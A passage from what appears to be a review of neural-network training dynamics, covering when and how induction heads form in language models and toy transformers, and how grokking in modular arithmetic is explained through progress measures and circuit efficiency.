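With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16 texts, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, it predicts about 780 steps, or about 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The formula does not predict how long the rise takes. Checkpoints in these runs were 1 million tokens apart between 1 and 10 million tokens, 10 million apart up to 100 million, and 100 million apart after that, so a late rise could fall almost entirely between two checkpoints.

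The apparent timing of the phase change also depended slightly on the measurement used. In one run, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences rose a little later than its attention to the right tokens. The average rank of the correct next token among all possible tokens also improved earlier than accuracy.

Aoyama and colleagues then selected training texts to control how many contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the rise steeper but had no significant effect on when it began. When only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair, induction heads didn't form at all. In the two-layer linear network, a stronger pattern both shortens the plateau and steepens the rise. The language models may behave the same way, since the estimated trend was towards an earlier start with more repetition and there were few runs in which to detect it.

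Frequent repetition is not enough to produce induction heads if a repeated token is rarely followed by the same token as before. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 60 models on generated sequences and controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, even if 90% of tokens were reappearances.

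### Which training examples build the head

A sudden rise might have a sudden cause in the data, such as a run of unusually repetitive text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample $z$ strengthens a given head, using the score

$$-\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

Here $f$ measures how much the head contributes to predicting the correct token on repeated random sequences, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. All three are treated as functions of the head's weights alone. The score estimates how much $f$ would change if the sample counted for slightly more in training.

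They retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters from scratch, saving checkpoints often, and scored every sample from the period when the induction heads formed. For the smallest model, this meant about a million samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. The highest-scoring tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive score. Many of them were highly repetitive XML, LaTeX, code, or strings of meaningless characters.

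The scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining. When they ignored the gradients from the highest-scoring samples (at most 10% of the total), induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they added copies of these samples, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. In-context learning improved and worsened along with the heads. These results are causal evidence from a standard architecture trained on ordinary text, which the smeared-key models couldn't provide because their architecture was modified. Repetitive text might still improve in-context learning without acting through induction heads, and Chen's team acknowledges that a hidden common cause remains possible.

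The high-scoring samples were spread evenly over the steps the researchers examined, as expected in a well-shuffled corpus. This is evidence against a burst of special data as the trigger. The samples were also interchangeable. In the smallest model, the researchers replaced the high-scoring samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring ones from earlier or later in the window, and these did much better than random replacements.

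Chen and colleagues also masked a random 95% of all samples in the window, and the induction scores still rose. They call this a "non-trivial increase", which doesn't show that the heads formed fully. The timing formula makes the result less surprising, because it predicts that with a batch one-twentieth of the size, the rise begins after about three times as many steps rather than twenty times as many. The comparison is loose because the masking began only once the window had opened.

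Model size may matter more for the end of the rise than for its start. All four Pythia models trained on 1,024 samples per step, but the researchers' chosen window ended at about step 2,000 for the smallest and step 800 for the largest. This doesn't contradict Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula predicts only the start and whose smallest models had 50 million parameters.

### What steady accumulation leaves open

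Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form by "steady accumulation". Training on ordinary text keeps changing the head in the same direction throughout the window, and the head's score rises sharply once the model has trained on enough text. This explains how a sudden change can happen without a sudden change in the data. It also fits the retraining results, in which models trained with and without extra high-scoring samples eventually reached similar scores.

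A new head can form even when the pressure from the data is steady. In the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers also measured how far the right token's score fell when they ablated the main induction head. This drop grew over the same steps as the head's attention to the right tokens. If the head had already been attending correctly and only later gained influence, its attention would have risen first. By these measures, the head formed during the window, mostly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, a relative width of 0.5.

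It is also unclear what accumulates before the rise. It might be part of the circuit, but the attribution scores cover only the induction head's own weights, so they miss any sample that helps indirectly by strengthening the previous-token head. Chen and colleagues refer to a critical threshold in the number of training tokens but don't explain why there should be one.

The two-layer linear network shows that a sharp rise can occur without a threshold when each layer's growth depends on the other's strength. The induction circuit could form similarly, because the previous-token head and the induction head are each of limited use for copying without the other. Improving either head would then strengthen the pressure to improve the other. To test this, researchers have to measure the parts of the circuit separately, before the whole circuit works.

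## The induction circuit taken apart in small models

The parts of an induction circuit are hard to study separately in a language model, because the model learns many other things from ordinary text at the same time. Several groups have instead trained small transformers on artificial tasks that call for an induction circuit. They know what each part of the circuit should compute in these tasks, so they can remove a part or supply it ready-made.

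### Eight heads for one job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the two again for the network to label. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to look up the answer in the sequence. The standard version had 50 characters and five labels.

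Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%. Guessing among five labels would give 20%, so the network had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%, and the network also did well on characters and label pairs it hadn't seen in training.

Singh and colleagues measured a head's induction strength as its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. As accuracy rose, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Head 3 was the first and the strongest.

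In the finished network, ablating Head 3 still left accuracy at around 98%, and ablating any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference. The researchers then ablated every second-layer head except one. Accuracy was 98% with only Head 3 and 75% with only Head 2. When they switched the heads on one after another, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell each time, even if they left Head 3 out. The heads' contributions therefore add up, but ablating one head at a time hides this because the remaining heads are enough to keep accuracy high.

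The extra heads also made learning faster. Singh's team trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each of the eight heads. The network learned the task every time, but the sudden improvement came later than with all eight active. Head 3 was also the fastest on its own. But Head 1, the second to form in the full network, was the third slowest on its own, so the heads seem to affect one another's development. The first layer contained three previous-token heads, some of which fed several induction heads, so the circuit is a set of overlapping paths.

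The induction heads formed during the sudden improvement, and an older mechanism lost influence. Early in training, the first-layer heads reduced the loss by acting directly on the output, but cutting this direct path in the finished network lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The heads may not have stopped affecting the output in the same way, however. If they had only favoured the two labels in the sequence over the other three, they could still be doing so, and cutting the path would make no difference once the induction heads had picked out the right label.

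### Three parts multiplied together

A small example shows why a circuit might appear suddenly when its parts develop smoothly. Suppose the circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its effect on the output is their product. If each part grows linearly from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, the product at step $t$ is $(t/100)^3$. At step 50, each part is at half strength, but the circuit's effect is only an eighth of its final value. The effect reaches 10% at about step 46, 50% at step 79 and 90% at step 97, so the rise is late but not very steep.

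In training, the parts don't grow independently. Singh and colleagues describe a model with three interacting vectors. If each vector is a single number and the target for the product is 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

with matching equations for $b$ and $c$. This is the earlier case of three matrices in a linear network. If all three parts start at 0.1, each grows at first about a hundred times more slowly than it would if the other two were complete.

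Clamping a part means holding it at a chosen value throughout training while the rest of the network learns. The table shows how the product changes when some parts are clamped at 1 and the others start at 0.1.

| Parts clamped | 10% of change | 50% of change | 90% of change | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96 | 9.15 | 9.96 | 0.22 |
| One | 1.25 | 2.31 | 3.40 | 0.93 |
| Two | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.2 |

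The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2 units of time in every row, but the preceding delay shrinks from 8 units to 0.1. With two parts clamped, the third grows fastest at the start and then levels off, so there is no initial plateau.

### Clamping the real circuit

Singh's team applied the same idea to the transformer, using only Head 3 in the second layer. Clamping the first layer by fixing its weights still leaves the second layer to learn where to read its results, because the first layer can write them into the running total in many different directions. A network given a finished first layer learned much faster when that layer came from a run with the same random starting weights as its own than when it came from a run with different ones. The starting weights evidently influence which directions the circuit will use, long before the circuit works.

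The researchers therefore clamped activations instead of weights. For example, they supplied perfect matching by setting the head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. They supplied perfect copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output.

| Supplied ready-made | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
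| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the current token with these copies, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and treated the third as easy.

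Experiments with different data supported the division into three subcircuits. When the researchers added more characters, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying, and when they added more labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network's loss. The three subcircuits appeared with all five sets of starting weights tested, although in some of these runs the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

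Clamping can give a different result from a progress measure. For their progress measure, Singh's team gave the induction head perfect attention at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, so that only copying could still cause errors, and measured the loss. This loss also fell suddenly. But when they clamped the head's attention to be perfect throughout training, copying improved smoothly.

In the checkpoints of the ordinary run, copying also developed abruptly, because it had little effect on the loss until the other parts began to work. Clamping shows how copying would have developed if those parts had been ready. Each of the three subcircuits therefore develops gradually only when the others are already in place. A sudden rise in a progress measure doesn't show that the part it tracks would be slow or difficult to learn on its own.

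### Nineteen numbers instead of thousands of weights

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced a similar task to a handful of numbers. Their network reads $N$ items, each followed by its label, then reads one of the items again and has to output its label. It has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. Each layer's output goes into a separate part of the network's internal state, so the outputs don't mix. When each item consists of 32 numbers, the network has 28,672 weights.

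Muşat and colleagues proved that under certain conditions these weights always remain a combination of 19 fixed patterns. All weights must start at zero, every training step must use the whole data distribution, and the data must have no preferred direction. A single number, which they call a pseudo-parameter, gives the strength of each pattern. Only three were large at the end of training, and together they make up an induction head:

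- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a copy of the same item.
- $\gamma$ sends the label found in this way to the output.

The researchers tested two hypotheses. The first, which they attribute to Olsson and colleagues, was that the loss becomes low when an induction head emerges. The loss did fall as these three pseudo-parameters grew. The second was that the head emerges without help from the other 16. To test this, they held those 16 at zero and trained only the three. The loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly sooner, so in this task the head needed no temporary mechanism to form.

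For the three-number version, they also worked out how emergence time depends on context length, under further assumptions, including that all items and labels are at right angles to one another and that the question is always about the last pair. They counted a pseudo-parameter as having emerged when it reached 1/2, and the order was always $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. When the number of pairs, $N$, is large, the time until $\gamma$ emerges grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the total time about four times as long.

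The order follows from what each part can achieve before the others work. Untrained attention averages everything in the context. This average includes the right label, so sending it to the output already reduces the loss a little, and $\gamma$ grows. The first layer's average also leaves a weak trace of each item at its label, which $\beta$ can use for matching. The trace gets weaker with more pairs. Sharper attention in the first layer helps only once the second layer uses it, so $\alpha$ comes last.

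The head is still far from working when $\alpha$ reaches 1/2. With 16 pairs, the final item then gives the right label about 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% if it attended to everything equally. Growth accelerates from there. For long contexts, the equations show $\alpha$ reaching 1/2 about two-thirds of the way to the drop in the loss, so the time to the drop is also proportional to $N^2$.

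This is formation in the strictest sense, since all the weights start at zero and there is nothing to reweight. But the network keeps using the output connection $\gamma$ from its first, crude solution. This connection at first passes on an average of the whole context, and later passes on the label that the induction head finds.

### Counting symbols, then counting pairs

In ordinary text, different words can follow the same word, so a good prediction has to be a set of probabilities. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The training sequences usually had 100 symbols of two or three kinds. Each came from a new chain, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself.

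It could do this in several ways. The uniform strategy gives every symbol the same probability. The unigram strategy counts how often each symbol has occurred so far. The bigram strategy counts what has followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If symbol $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, $c_{ij}$ of them $j$, the bigram estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

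where $k$ is the number of different symbols. With three symbols, if six of ten successors were the same, that symbol gets a probability of 7/13, or about 54%. Edelman and colleagues call a head that does this a statistical induction head. It attends to all the positions that follow an earlier copy of the current symbol, so its output reflects how often each successor occurred.

Early in training, a two-layer transformer's predictions were closest to the uniform strategy. They then stayed closest to the unigram strategy for a long plateau before moving rapidly to the bigram strategy. Ten runs with different seeds went through the same stages, with plateaus of slightly different lengths. One-layer transformers never got much beyond the unigram level, even with about eight times as much training. In a harder version of the task, where each symbol depended on the previous two, the network went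 through a fourth stage, in which it used the statistics of triples of symbols.

The statistical induction head formed during training. Attention was uniform at the start, and by the end the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one. The unigram strategy very probably lost its influence, because it needs attention spread over the whole sequence and neither layer still had that pattern. Partway through training, the two strategies may have coexisted. Edelman's team proved that a simplified model's output after two suitably sized training steps is a weighted sum of the unigram and bigram strategies. The experiment therefore seems to show both formation and reweighting, with the induction head eventually replacing the unigram strategy, although the researchers didn't ablate anything to measure each strategy's influence.

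### Does the simpler solution get in the way?

To test whether the long unigram plateau helps or hinders learning the bigram solution, Edelman and colleagues trained some transformers only on chains in which every symbol is equally common in the long run, so counting single symbols is useless. They trained others on a mixture of 75% such chains and 25% chains in which the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, for which counting single symbols is the best approach. They compared the networks after equal numbers of sequences of the first kind. The networks trained on the mixture took longer to learn, even though they had seen more data in total. In the paper's first version, they tried a range of mixtures and found that learning was faster, without long plateaus, when single-symbol counts carried little information.

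This is good evidence that data favouring the simpler solution slow down the later one, but weaker evidence that the simpler mechanism itself causes the delay, because the experiment changed the data and did not block the mechanism. The extra sequences also change the gradients in other ways. Researchers could use clamping to separate the two explanations, by blocking the unigram strategy throughout training and keeping the data the same. Edelman's team say only that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one.

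Their theory doesn't explain the delay either. In the simplified model, the second layer has to start matching symbols before the first layer gets any signal to look one step back. When the model trains on a mixture, the sequences that favour unigrams supply nearly all of the first step's gradient, which begins to align the second layer. In this respect, the simpler data help the later solution get started. The theory does explain why the second layer learns first, which agrees with the order that Muşat and colleagues found.

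### What changes with natural text

A result from an artificial task can fail to hold in language models, as the effect of context length shows. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long. In the language models of Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context length reduces the number of steps before induction heads start to form by about 35%, although the models see about 30% more tokens by then. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Extra pairs in the artificial task are only distractions, and the network makes one prediction per sequence. Longer texts contain more repetition, and a language model learns from its prediction at every position.

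The artificial tasks also leave out other reasons for parts of the circuit to form. A language model can use a previous-token head to predict common phrases, so this head might develop before any induction head uses it. One of the three factors in the product would then already be large, making the wait shorter and the rise less abrupt. Researchers can't easily test this by clamping in a large model, because they would have to know the ideal activations for a part that may serve several purposes.

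*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that data are unlimited in the Markov-chain experiments, where every sequence comes from a new chain. The character task likewise gives each character a new label every time. The network cannot succeed at either task by memorising answers, so these experiments cannot show what happens when an induction circuit has to compete with memorised knowledge, as it does in a language model.

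## Delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic

A network trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples can memorise the answers. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that such a network may still learn the general rule much later. They trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The networks received each number as an unrelated symbol and had to fill in the table entries that the researchers had held back.

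The network trained on half of the division table and reached close to perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get close to perfect. Researchers usually describe grokking as a sharp rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect, but how sharp the rise looks here depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis, which gives each power of ten equal space, the rise fits into one of six intervals. On a linear axis, it could take up to nine-tenths of the run.

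The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. In another of the tasks, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, reducing it by one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

Induction circuits can show the same delay. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences. When every step used new sequences, training and test loss dropped sharply at the same time. When they limited training to 512 examples, the transformer memorised these first and the test loss dropped later. Their main experiment was on modular addition, where they could work out in detail what the network computes.

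### Adding numbers on a circle

The main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It learned to add modulo 113 from a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every training step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Training lasted 40,000 epochs and included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

The network adds by rotation. For a frequency $k$, it represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. These give the position of a point on a circle. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$, the attention heads and the MLP combine them with the identities

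$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

The output layer scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies $w_k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each unit is a seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are about −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The possible answers then score as follows:

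| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding the second increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves are both high only at the right answer. A larger modulus requires more frequencies. Modulo 113, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

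The main network relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from its scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the key frequencies, its performance fell to chance. Four networks trained with other seeds learned the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four key frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda's team turned these two ablations into progress measures and computed them throughout training. For both measures, they first wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

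- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at the key frequencies, plus a constant, remain. It measures how well the general circuit would do without the rest of the network.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. It measures how well the rest of the network would do without the general circuit. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should do it little harm.

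The researchers divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely change, but the network starts using a different mechanism to answer the training examples. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from "the gradual amplification of structured mechanisms encoded in the weights", followed by the removal of the memorised solution. All five seeds went through the same phases and finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

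Circuit formation takes 20% of the run, with a relative width of about 1.5, and cleanup takes 11.5%, with a relative width of about 0.4. The paper doesn't give 10% and 90% points, so these figures use the phase boundaries. Grokking in this network therefore combines gradual formation with replacement, and the most visible change comes near the end.

### Why test accuracy rises so late

The memorised solution and the general circuit both favour the right answer on a training pair, so their contributions add up. On a test pair, the memorised solution can favour a wrong answer, and the general circuit has to outweigh it.

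Suppose the general circuit adds $g$ to the score of the right answer. The memorised solution adds $m$ to the score of the right answer on each training pair, but to the score of one wrong answer on each test pair. All other answers score 0. If $g$ rises from 2 to 10 while $m$ falls from 10 to 2, with their sum fixed at 12, the training loss stays at about 0.0007. The test loss falls from 8.0 to 0.8 when both equal 6, and to 0.005 by the end. Test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% when $g$ overtakes $m$, as it did in the example of Anna and Tom.

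The real network behaved similarly. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier than it did in the intact network. The general circuit could already solve the task, but other contributions to the scores still interfered with its output.

Removing these contributions is only part of the explanation. The restricted loss changes slope when grokking begins, so the general circuit also develops differently from then on. By then the excluded loss had been rising for 8,000 epochs, which suggests that the memorised solution had lost much of its ability to answer the training pairs long before the test loss dropped.

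Weight decay seems to drive both circuit formation and cleanup. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or other regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting), the networks in this study never grokked. Some grokked when the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

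The delay also depends on the amount of training data. When trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the same kind of network generalised straight away. It still learned the sine-and-cosine algorithm, so this circuit can form without the long delay.

### Where progress measures come from

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) began the search for hidden progress with a different task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on sparse parities, where the label is whether the sum of $k$ particular bits in a random string of $n$ bits is odd or even, and the network has to discover which bits these are.

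If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess with two of the three bits right predicts the label no better than a guess with none right, so accuracy does not rise as a guess gets closer to the correct set. Most of the networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved rapidly.

The theoretical analysis by Barak and colleagues shows that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this advantage. This explains why training does not behave like a random search for those bits. A random search would sometimes succeed very early, which never happened in a million trials. They also found that the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on the random choice of examples. In an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the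 time before the network solves the task.

These networks received new examples at every step, so they had no memorised solution to remove. Hidden progress can therefore occur without competition from memorisation. The plateau also depends on the network, since it was absent in some wide networks whose neurons raised their input to a power.

Nanda's team took up the idea and looked for measures that change earlier and more smoothly than behaviour does and are causally linked to its later jump. They worked backwards from a trained network, whereas Barak's team had started from a theory of which mechanism training would amplify.

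### A cheaper circuit that takes longer to learn

Nanda's measures describe how the general circuit replaces the memorised solution but don't fully explain why. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces higher scores for the same parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The network minimises

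$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even with perfect training accuracy, higher scores for the right answers still reduce the prediction loss. Larger weights raise the scores but also increase the penalty. The network can therefore reduce its total loss by moving weight from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one.

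On this account, grokking requires three conditions: the network has both a memorising circuit and a general one, the general circuit is more efficient, and the general circuit is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that gave each circuit a ready-made table of answers, so that training changed only how much each table contributed to the output. When all three conditions held, the test loss fell late. When the general circuit was made less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits developed at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss. Like the simple model that Nam and colleagues used for parity tasks, the simulation reproduces the learning curves by reweighting alone.

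The theory also predicts that real networks have a critical dataset size at which memorising and general circuits are equally efficient. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional example, whereas a general circuit handles new examples without any change, so memorising should be more efficient below that size.

To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data to make them rely almost entirely on the sine-and-cosine algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same score. The networks using the algorithm didn't, although efficiency varied a lot between seeds.

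"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. When a network that had learned from all the pairs was trained further on a subset below a certain size, its accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The threshold hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory had predicted. Ungrokking also occurred in other arithmetic and permutation tasks. A memorised solution seems to have replaced the general one, the reverse of what happens in grokking. The network probably had to form that memorised solution during the additional training, because it had originally seen every pair.

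Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, where two equally efficient circuits leave the network with middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way. In another run, with 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. They suspect that the network had learned a more efficient general circuit. Semi-grokking is a weaker test than ungrokking, because the theory also allowed one circuit to take over completely.

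However, the critical size varies with the network's starting point. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already generalised fell to that level with only 800–1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept "oversimplified" because the starting weights and how training proceeds affect which circuits a network finds.

A bigger problem is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example. Varma's team suggest that gradient descent itself may favour the general circuit, much as weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They also don't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

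### A few neurons take over from many

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) describe a similar competition between groups of neurons in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 40-bit strings in which three bits determined the label. Unlike most of Barak's networks, theirs trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, which it could memorise.

At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on many neurons. Afterwards, six or eight were enough in each of five runs. A network can compute the parity of three bits with six or eight neurons by matching particular combinations of the bits, so they suspect that the remaining neurons do this.

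They then traced the neurons of the final sparse network back through training. On average, these neurons' weights were about as large as the other neurons' until slightly before test accuracy jumped. Then they grew rapidly, while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. The sparse group's predictions also began to match the full network's, while the remaining neurons' predictions matched the full network's less and less.

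This growth is much more abrupt than circuit formation in Nanda's network, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. A neuron's incoming weights could gradually turn towards the three relevant bits without growing in overall size, and a measure of size alone would not show that change.

The dense network, too, does more than look up memorised answers. In a separate experiment on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers, such as getting 4 + 5 from a memorised 5 + 4. For division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

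Competition between circuits can't be the only route to grokking. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch between how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is lowest at an intermediate size. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in algorithmic tasks. The explanation is compatible with Varma's theory, but it means that a late rise in test accuracy isn't by itself evidence of a new circuit.

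### How far to trust a progress measure

Restricted and excluded loss depend on hindsight, because researchers need the finished network to identify the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided this by computing the excluded loss for all 56 distinct frequencies at each checkpoint and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This method doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will use, but it does require knowing to look for frequencies, which the researchers learned from trained networks. The need for hindsight is a serious obstacle to predicting what will happen in a run, though not to reconstructing it afterwards. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their measures to predict when the test loss will drop.

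The measures are also specific to modular addition. According to Varma and colleagues, *A toy model of universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the results to other groups, such as groups of permutations. A group is a mathematical system in which any two elements combine into a third. The extension makes modular addition look less like a special case, but the measures still depend on knowing the mathematical structure of the task.

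Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tried to avoid this dependence. They measured how groups of neurons share information, using the quantity

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\right].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $Z$ is the set of $n$ variables, and $Z_{-j}$ is that set without variable $j$. For three copies of the same random bit, $\Omega$ is +1, which indicates redundancy. If the third bit is instead 1 when the first two differ and 0 when they match, $\Omega$ is −1, which indicates synergy because the relationship appears only in all three together.

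In small networks trained on addition modulo 97, synergy peaked early in the runs that later grokked. With weak weight decay, it then fell and rose again before the network generalised. Clauw and colleagues conclude that grokking is an "emergent phase transition" caused by neurons working together. They describe some of the changes as rapid but don't say how long they took, and cooperation between neurons could also develop gradually. The evidence that the synergistic groups cause generalisation is also weak, because in some cases the selected neurons did only slightly better than the rest when the researchers trained each group separately. They call the work preliminary.

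Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that earlier measures detect properties of networks with small weights without proving that small weights require those properties. They argue that weight decay spreads the network's representations of the numbers evenly, and that the choice of training pairs limits how accurate the network can become. Their own measure is the average distance between the representations $\phi$ of consecutive numbers,

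$$\mathrm{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert,$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $\phi(p)=\phi(0)$. This is simple to compute, but its link to the addition algorithm is unclear. A network that sees numbers as unrelated symbols has no reason to treat 5 and 6 as neighbours. At frequency 52 in Nanda's network, consecutive numbers are almost on opposite sides of the circle. The distance would also shrink if all the representations simply got smaller. Gu and colleagues report that their measure changes almost exactly as the test loss does, which makes it a good substitute for the test loss but not an early sign of progress.

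Smoothness alone is not a good reason to choose a measure. Many quantities change smoothly during training, including the sum of the squared weights, and most are weak evidence of when a particular mechanism starts to matter. Restricted loss partly shares this weakness, because it measures what the general circuit could do alone rather than what it does in the intact network.

The gap between excluded loss and ordinary training loss is better evidence, because it measures the effect of removing the circuit. In Nanda's main run, this gap began to widen at about epoch 1,400, but test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400. The circuit therefore influenced the network's answers to training pairs thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. This means that the epoch at which a mechanism starts to affect the network's answers depends on the inputs.

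## Learning from context and learning in weights: two strategies in one network

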